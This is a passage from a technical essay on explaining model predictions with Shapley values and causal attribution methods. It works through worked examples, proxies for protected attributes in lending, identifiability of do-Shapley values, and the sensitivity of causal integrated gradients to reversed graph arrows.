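For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and the average is 3/4. Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees the output, and while x1 is 1, x2 can't change it. So x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant, and all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition also make x1 the only cause of the output's being 1. Yet the Shapley values are

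φ1 = ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 0 and φ2 = ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4.

We can see how this happens by calculating the attributions separately for each reference input. With the reference (0, 0), the attributions are (1/2, 1). With (0, 1), they are (−1/2, 0). The other two references contribute nothing because they already have x1 = 1. When we average over all four, the two contributions of x1 cancel, while x2 gets 1/4. So x1 mattered in both comparisons in which the output differed, but it raised the output in one and lowered it in the other.

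Marques-Silva and Huang present a decision tree with four binary features in which the only irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can get credit while relevant ones get none, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in Boolean functions with any number of variables. The examples assume independent features, so marginal and conditional Shapley values agree on them, and switching between the two methods does not avoid the problem.

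The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion that Shapley values are flawed follows only if they should measure relevance in the logical sense. They are meant to divide 1/4, the gap between the prediction and the average, and a feature can help account for that gap without being able to alter the prediction at this input. The examples do refute the common reading that a zero means the feature didn't matter and a large value means it did.

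Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function, not Shapley's rule, and want to replace that function with one based on sufficiency. The simplest version sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 if they don't. In their example this gives (1, 0), as it should. In the switch example it gives (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), so x3 now gets some credit. It still gives (1/2, 1/2) for both AND and OR.

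Sufficiency also has problems. The guarantee has to hold for every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. If two features always agree and the model returns the first, the second is irrelevant only because we consider inputs in which they differ. If we restrict the test to inputs that occur, either feature guarantees the prediction, so both become relevant. This is the same dispute as the one about off-manifold inputs. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that finding the relevant features is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

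Software errors in computing Shapley values are easy to mistake for flaws in their definition. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that, in a test with a small neural network, the SHAP library marked some inputs as relevant although all their connections had zero weight. These inputs are dummies, meaning they cannot affect the output, so their exact marginal Shapley values are zero. The library most likely gave them credit because it estimated the values from a limited sample.

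### Influence without credit, and credit without information

The zeros for x3 in the switch and for x1 in Létoffé's example already contradict the second claim. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, adds a case in which every feature gets credit but the amounts say little. Let f be the product of d independent features, each with mean zero. If even one feature is unknown, its average of zero makes the whole expected product zero. The value function is therefore 0 for every set except the full one, and each feature gets

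φi = f(x) / d,

whatever its own value is. For f = x1·x2 and the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/2. But adding 1 to x1 would raise the output by only 0.1, while adding 1 to x2 would raise it by 10.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that for such models the Shapley value does not show which change in the data would alter the prediction most. They are right, but the equal split still makes sense, because setting either feature to its average of zero would make the output zero, so both were equally necessary for it. The result also depends on the reference point. If the reference is (1, 1) instead of the average, the baseline Shapley values are 4.95 and −4.95, which distinguish the unusually large factor from the unusually small one.

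The same work shows that a positive attribution doesn't tell a person whether to raise or lower a feature. Suppose f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, and someone with x = 1 gets the maximum of 2, so their single feature has an attribution of +2. They may conclude that raising x would help, but any change would lower their score.

Model builders can also deliberately hide a feature's influence. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on a protected feature in realistic cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. An auditor who takes a small attribution to mean a small influence would clear such a model.

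People don't always want every influence to get credit, either. Kumar and colleagues use the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of a beetle that grows long wings if it has either of two mutations and lives at a certain temperature. To explain why a beetle with both mutations differs from a short-winged one, Lipton would mention the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. If the short-winged beetle has neither mutation and lives at another temperature, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Kumar and colleagues think this division conflicts with how people explain things. However, the temperature still ranks first, as Lipton would prefer, and a breeder who wants to know what could be removed without changing the wings would also need to know about the mutations.

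### A root cause that works through other features

Once the features can affect one another, we have to decide whether an influence that reaches the program through another feature counts. Beckers adapts an example in which a bank grants a loan if

income + 5·savings > 225,000.

A bank scores loan applicants by adding their income to five times their savings, and it approves only scores above 225,000. Savings are 0.3 times income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 scores 200,000, so the bank refuses the loan. If savings stay the same, the applicant's income has to rise by a little over 25,000. If savings rise with income, each extra unit of income adds 1 + 5·0.3 = 2.5 to the score, so a rise of a little over 10,000 is enough.

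Suppose now that the bank's program reads only savings, and we ask whether income explains the refusal. Someone who wants to limit the explanation to the program can answer, as in the case of the gene and the protein, that savings explain the decision and income explains the savings. Tracing causes further back also has no natural end, since income depends on education, education on the parents' wealth, and so on. An attribution would have to stop wherever the list of features happened to end.

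The best reply from the other side is that we normally still call something a cause when it works through a later step. Smoking causes deaths, though it does so through cancer. If a higher income would have led to a loan, then low income was one reason for the refusal, and an applicant deciding whether to change jobs needs to know that. The program's inputs aren't an especially natural place to stop tracing causes either, as the body mass index program showed.

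Beckers considers feature attribution appropriate for explaining a model's behaviour, but argues that explanations meant to guide action require a causal model of the world. He adds that such explanations must name the variables that have to be left alone. For example, a loan applicant who is told that 10,000 more in income is enough will still not get the loan if they then spend part of their savings. A single attribution for income cannot include that condition, whichever method produces it.

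Even when attributions follow causes in the world, not every contribution to a sufficient condition deserves credit. In another of Beckers's examples, a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers, which put it out. The fire and the working sprinklers together guarantee that the building does not burn down, but it would be absurd to credit the fire with saving the building. Beckers's definition excludes the fire because having no fire would have guaranteed the same outcome without relying on the sprinklers. Causal Shapley values do not exclude such contributions, which is why they credited the breakfast in the glucose example.

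### A proxy for a protected attribute

The hardest case for the principle is a lender whose model leaves out a protected attribute but uses a close substitute. Suppose the model refuses everyone who lives in one district, where 90% of group A and 10% of group B live. The groups are equally large, so the model refuses half of all applicants. When it refuses an applicant from group A, does their membership of that group explain the refusal?

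The marginal Shapley value is 0.5 for the district and 0 for group membership. The conditional Shapley values are 0.3 and 0.2, because knowing the group raises the expected rate of refusal from 50% to 90%. Some auditors see crediting the group as an advantage. Kumar and colleagues cite Adler and others, who want to detect indirect influence through proxies, as in redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. They contrast this view with that of Merrick and Taly, who find it paradoxical to credit a feature that the function doesn't depend on. Kumar and colleagues think both marginal and conditional values lead to serious problems.

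The conditional values are harder to defend for a second applicant, who lives in the same district but belongs to group B. The program applies the same rule and refuses this person too. The conditional values are now 0.7 for the district and −0.2 for the group, as if belonging to group B had counted in the applicant's favour, although it made no difference to what the program did. The values reflect how common refusals are in each group, but they are presented as contributions to one person's decision.

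As in the bicycle example, conditional values also can't distinguish between different causal histories. The group's conditional value is 0.2 in all of the following cases. The lender may have chosen the district because it stands in for the group. The attribute then influenced the design of f, which is a serious charge, but no method that takes f as given can reveal it. The evidence would be in the lender's records. Or landlords elsewhere may have turned away members of group A, in which case the group's causal Shapley value would also be 0.2. If a common cause accounts for the whole correlation, the group's causal Shapley value would be 0.

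Someone who wants the attribute to get credit can reply that giving it zero would do more harm than giving it an imprecise number. The model refuses group A nine times as often as group B, and if a report gives group membership zero credit, the lender could use the report to claim that the model has nothing to do with group membership. A person from group A would reasonably feel that the report leaves out what makes the refusal suspicious.

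The most convincing response is to report the disparity separately from the attributions. The refusal rates are 90% and 10%, a gap of 80 percentage points. Calculating this gap requires no causal assumptions. The gap also doesn't shrink when the analyst adds another correlated feature to the calculation, or change sign from one refused applicant to the next, as a conditional attribution can. A report can handle other associations the same way. If body mass index helps to predict the output of the mortality model, which doesn't use it, the report can state the correlation without calling it a contribution.

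Giving the two figures separate names helps only if the reader sees both. An auditor has to think of measuring the disparity and has to know each applicant's group, although a conditional attribution for the group requires the same data. An analyst can also combine the two kinds of report by using quantitative input influence to divide the disparity among the program's inputs. Here, the district accounts for all 80 points.

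## What a causal attribution needs to know and compute

An analyst who reports a causal Shapley value for group membership in the lending example has to know, or assume, whether the group affects where people live or only shares a common cause with it. The methods differ in how much of this knowledge they require:

| Attribution | What the data must supply | What the analyst must know about causes |
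|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | Rows to use as references | Nothing |
| Conditional Shapley values | The distribution of the absent features given each set of known ones | Nothing |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | The same, for the sets that the permitted orders produce | A partial order of causes and effects |
| Causal Shapley values | The distribution of the absent features given their causes, and sometimes given other features | A partial order, and whether hidden common causes explain the remaining correlations |
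| do-Shapley values | The joint distribution of the features and the outcome | A full graph, including where hidden common causes act |
| Shapley Flow | A function that computes each feature from its causes | A full graph |
| Causal integrated gradients | The average of each feature given its direct causes | A full graph without cycles |

### Partial knowledge

Few analysts can specify every causal link among a dozen features, but many can say that age comes before income. Heskes and colleagues represent such partial knowledge in a causal chain graph, which sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. Features in earlier groups may affect those in later groups. Within a group, the analyst doesn't have to say which feature affects which, but must decide whether the correlations come from hidden common causes or from mutual influence.

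Suppose the season forms the first group, and temperature and humidity form the second. When the season and temperature are known but the humidity is missing, the method draws a humidity value from days in that season. It uses all of those days if hidden common causes link temperature and humidity, but only the days with the known temperature if the two influence each other.

An analyst who knows nothing about the order can put all the features in one group but still has to choose between the two explanations. In the bicycle example, this choice alone decides whether the season gets 0 or 2.

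A chain graph also assumes that no hidden cause affects features in more than one group. If education is in an earlier group than income, and unrecorded family wealth affects both, the method will treat the whole correlation between them as an effect of education. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, describe the partial order as a way to avoid dealing with hidden common causes. Their own method allows for such causes but needs the full graph.

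### When data can determine an effect

Even with a correct graph, data can't always show what an intervention would do. An effect is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the observed variables together determine it.

Parafita and colleagues use the example of a company in which age affects education, and both affect salary. To find the effect of a degree, one can average over the ages of all employees:

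E[salary | do(degree)] = average over ages of E[salary | degree, age].

Suppose half the employees are young and half are old, and graduates earn 50,000 if young and 70,000 if old. If 80% of the graduates are young, the average graduate earns 54,000. Giving everyone a degree wouldn't change their ages, so the average salary would be 60,000. This calculation uses only observed quantities, so the effect is identifiable.

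*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this fails. A hidden variable U affects both a feature X and an outcome Y. In two possible worlds, X = U, but Y = X − U + noise in the first and Y is only noise in the second. Both worlds produce the same data because X and U cancel in the first. But setting X to 1 raises the expected outcome to 1 in the first world and leaves it at 0 in the second. The do-Shapley value of X is therefore 1 or 0, and no amount of data can show which.

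With ten features, do-Shapley values depend on the effects of setting 1,023 combinations of features. Witter and colleagues prove that if the effect of setting each single feature is identifiable, so is the effect of setting any combination. An analyst therefore needs to check only the ten single features. They prove this by showing that whenever a combination's effect is not identifiable, neither is the effect of some single feature that either belongs to the combination or affects the outcome only through it.

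The ID algorithm can run these checks from the graph before anyone trains a model, but it assumes the graph is correct. If an analyst leaves out U, the algorithm will classify the effect of X as identifiable, and in the first world the analyst will wrongly conclude that X has no effect.

### One causal model for every intervention

The usual way to estimate an identifiable effect is to derive an estimand, a formula like the one for salaries, and train a model for each of its terms. This is impractical for do-Shapley values because different sets of features can require different estimands.

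Parafita and colleagues instead train a single causal model that follows the given graph. The model learns to generate each variable from its causes until its data resemble the real data. To estimate the effect of an intervention, they fix the chosen features in this model, let it generate the others and average the outcome. The model's internal functions may differ from the real ones, but this doesn't matter for an identifiable effect, because every model that has the right graph and reproduces the data exactly gives the same answer.

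If the effect isn't identifiable, the trained model still returns a number. In the example with U, training could produce a model of either world, and the analyst would get 1 or 0 with no sign that anything was wrong. The guarantee also assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring, so it doesn't cover impossible combinations such as a retired nine-year-old.

The graph can also reduce the number of calculations. If the season affects rentals only through the temperature, setting the season changes nothing once the temperature is set, so {temperature} and {season, temperature} have the same value. Parafita and colleagues store such values to avoid calculating them twice. Witter and colleagues sort all the sets into classes whose members must have the same value. Their algorithm starts with the full set of features and removes one feature at a time, choosing only features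 that can still affect the outcome while the others in the set are fixed. Each removal leads to another class, until the algorithm has reached them all. It then needs only one calculation per class to get the exact do-Shapley values.

If ten features form a single chain that leads to the outcome, the value of a set depends only on its member closest to the outcome, so ten calculations replace 1,023. There is no saving if every feature has its own arrow to the outcome. This limits the method's use for explaining predictions, because a model's output depends directly on every feature the model uses. Explaining a model that uses all ten features therefore still takes 1,023 calculations.

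In 156 real data sets, Witter and colleagues found that the number of classes was often far below the maximum. Once their estimator had calculated one value per class, only rounding error remained. Standard estimators still had errors after twice as many calculations. These tests show how quickly the method works for a given graph. Witter and colleagues learned the graphs from the data and treated them as correct, leaving the consequences of a wrong graph to future work.

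### Learning the graph and reweighting the credit

*Causal SHAP* tries to avoid the need for an expert by learning the graph from the data. It uses the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, which starts by linking every pair of variables. The algorithm removes a link if the two variables are independent, or become independent once some of the others are known, and then gives a direction to some of the remaining links. In the glucose example, breakfast and diabetes are independent until we know the glucose reading, which shows that both arrows point to glucose. But if there are only two variables and they are correlated, the algorithm can't determine which is the cause.

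Several graphs may therefore fit the data. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow in all of them, and the method uses the averages. It multiplies the strengths along each path from a feature to the outcome and adds up the paths to get the feature's total strength Wi. Each causal Shapley value is then multiplied by

γi = |Wi| / (|W1| + … + |Wn|),

and finally all the values are rescaled so that they add up to the prediction minus the average.

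Suppose the method finds the correct graph for the bicycle example. The causal values are 2 for the season and 4 for the temperature. The season's strength is 0.5·2 = 1 and the temperature's is 2, so the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. Reweighting gives about (0.67, 2.67), and rescaling gives (1.2, 4.8). The season loses credit because the method counts causal strength twice, once in the causal value function and again in the weights. The result also depends on the units. If the season's scale had ten times as many steps, its strength would be 0.1 and its final attribution about 0.15, unless the analyst standardised the features first.

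*Causal SHAP* proves three properties, including consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if its contribution to the model rises or stays the same for every set of other features. It proves consistency for the reweighted values and says that the rescaled values obviously have it too. They don't, and other axioms also fail:

| Axiom | After reweighting | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
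| Efficiency | Fails | Holds, unless the reweighted values add up to zero |
| Null player | Holds | Holds |
| Symmetry | Fails | Fails |
| Linearity | Holds | Fails |
| Consistency | Holds | Fails |

To see why, suppose two independent features have mean zero, and the model and the real outcome both follow f = x1 + 3·x2. For the input (6, −4/3), the causal Shapley values are (6, −4), which add up to 2. Multiplying them by their weights, 1/4 and 3/4, gives (1.5, −3), which adds up to −1.5. To restore the total of 2, the method then multiplies both values by −4/3 and gets (−2, 4). Now x1 has a negative attribution even though it raised the prediction, and x2 has a positive one even though it lowered it.

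If a new model gives x1 a coefficient of 4/3, the feature's contribution rises from 6 to 8. The weights stay the same because they depend on the outcome, not the model. But the final attribution of x1 falls from −2 to −8, which violates consistency. The method also violates linearity, because it returns 6 and −4 for the models x1 and 3·x2 separately but −2 and 4 for their sum.

Under the third property, missingness, any feature with no path to the outcome in the graph gets zero attribution. The graph describes the world rather than the model, so breakfast would get zero in the glucose example however much the model relied on it.

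### Following the graph along a gradient path

Michiels and colleagues reduce the computation by building on integrated gradients instead of Shapley values. Their method splits each feature's change from the reference to the input into a part that can be predicted from its direct causes and a remainder, and it credits the predicted part to those causes.

In the bicycle example, the season moves from 0 to 4 and the temperature from 0 to 3. The season accounts for 2 of the 3 units of temperature increase. The model multiplies temperature by 2, so the season gets 4 and the temperature gets 2, the same as under asymmetric Shapley values. The method needs an auxiliary model that predicts each feature from its causes, but not the full distribution of the absent features.

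Michiels and colleagues tested the new method on simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features. They compared how well each method ranked the features by how much setting each one alone would change the prediction. For root features, which have no causes in the graph, the new method's rankings were almost perfect, and those from causal Shapley values were nearly as good. Conditional values and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. The new method took minutes, while causal Shapley values took hours.

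The test favours causal methods because it measures effects in the simulated world. When the causal links are linear, a root feature's credit along all routes is the same quantity as the effect used to score it. Michiels and colleagues also gave the causal methods the true equations, although a version that learned the equations from data did nearly as well. They computed causal Shapley values from only ten random orders of the features, and four in the largest tests, which put that method at a disadvantage. The gain in speed is more convincing. Heskes and colleagues worked with seven features, whereas Michiels and colleagues explained predictions for 5,090 cells with 6,941 genes each in under four hours, including training the auxiliary model.

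Those cells came from an experiment with interferon-β, a protein that triggers defences against viruses. Nobody knows the full causal graph of the genes, so Michiels and colleagues built one from a database of known regulatory links. They had to delete 399 of its 12,136 arrows because the method can't handle cycles. The method ranked regulator genes that respond to interferon higher than its competitors did, but it was worse at finding genes whose own activity changed. In B cells, 64% of its top 100 genes had changed, compared with 94% for DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. One would expect this from a method that moves credit to upstream causes, which often change little themselves.

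### One reversed arrow

Michiels and colleagues compare methods on a model that depends equally on two features, where the first fully determines the second. To put numbers on it, let f = x1 + x2, let the features always be equal with mean zero, and let the input be (1, 1). The prediction is 2. The table shows what happens if the analyst draws the arrow the wrong way round:

| Method | Arrow from x1 to x2 | Arrow from x2 to x1 |
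|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Conditional | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Causal | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Asymmetric | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Causal integrated gradients | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

The last two methods move all the credit from one feature to the other. Causal Shapley values move half of it, because they also average over the order in which the effect comes first.

Michiels and colleagues tested how errors in the graph affect the method, using simulated cells for which they knew the true graph. They altered arrows among the main regulator genes and scored how well the method found those genes, on a scale where a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. With the correct graph, the method scored 97.8.

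| Change to the graph | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| True arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows do the most harm because they give credit to effects instead of their causes. False arrows do little harm, and Michiels and colleagues suggest this is because the auxiliary model has no real dependence to learn and gives them almost no weight. But if an analyst draws an arrow between two features with a hidden common cause, the auxiliary model would learn their real correlation as if it were a causal effect. An expert is also more likely to draw a mistaken arrow between correlated features than between unrelated ones.

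### How an analyst would find out

The usual checks don't reveal a reversed arrow in the causal graph. The attributions add up to the right total under either graph, and the model's predictions are the same. The fit of the auxiliary model doesn't distinguish the graphs either, because a linear regression of temperature on season explains the same share of the variance as a regression of season on temperature.

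Additional variables can help, as the glucose example shows, but only if no hidden cause produces the same pattern. Otherwise, the analyst has to rely on experiments or on knowledge of the subject, such as knowing that weather can't change the date. Averaging over the possible graphs doesn't solve the problem. In the bicycle example, the causal values are (2, 4) for one direction and (0, 6) for the other, so their average, (1, 5), is wrong in either case.

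Conditional values avoid this kind of error. They have estimation errors, but more data and better estimators can reduce those, and an analyst can compare estimators on held-out data. More data won't correct a reversed arrow and will only make the wrong attribution more precise.

A good graph can also make estimation easier. Conditional values need a separate distribution for every set of known features, whereas causal integrated gradients need only one prediction model for each feature that has causes. In the gene networks, each gene had about three links on average, so these models had few inputs. An analyst who knows the graph well may therefore estimate causal attributions more accurately than conditional ones.

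When some arrows are in doubt, the analyst can repeat the calculation with each plausible graph and report the range. This isn't necessary for season and temperature, where the direction of influence is clear. But obesity and sleep apnoea could influence each other in either direction, so if a model uses only the apnoea, obesity's causal share could range from 0 to 2 out of 6. Its marginal share is 0 under every graph, but a doctor can't learn from that whether treating the obesity would change the prediction.
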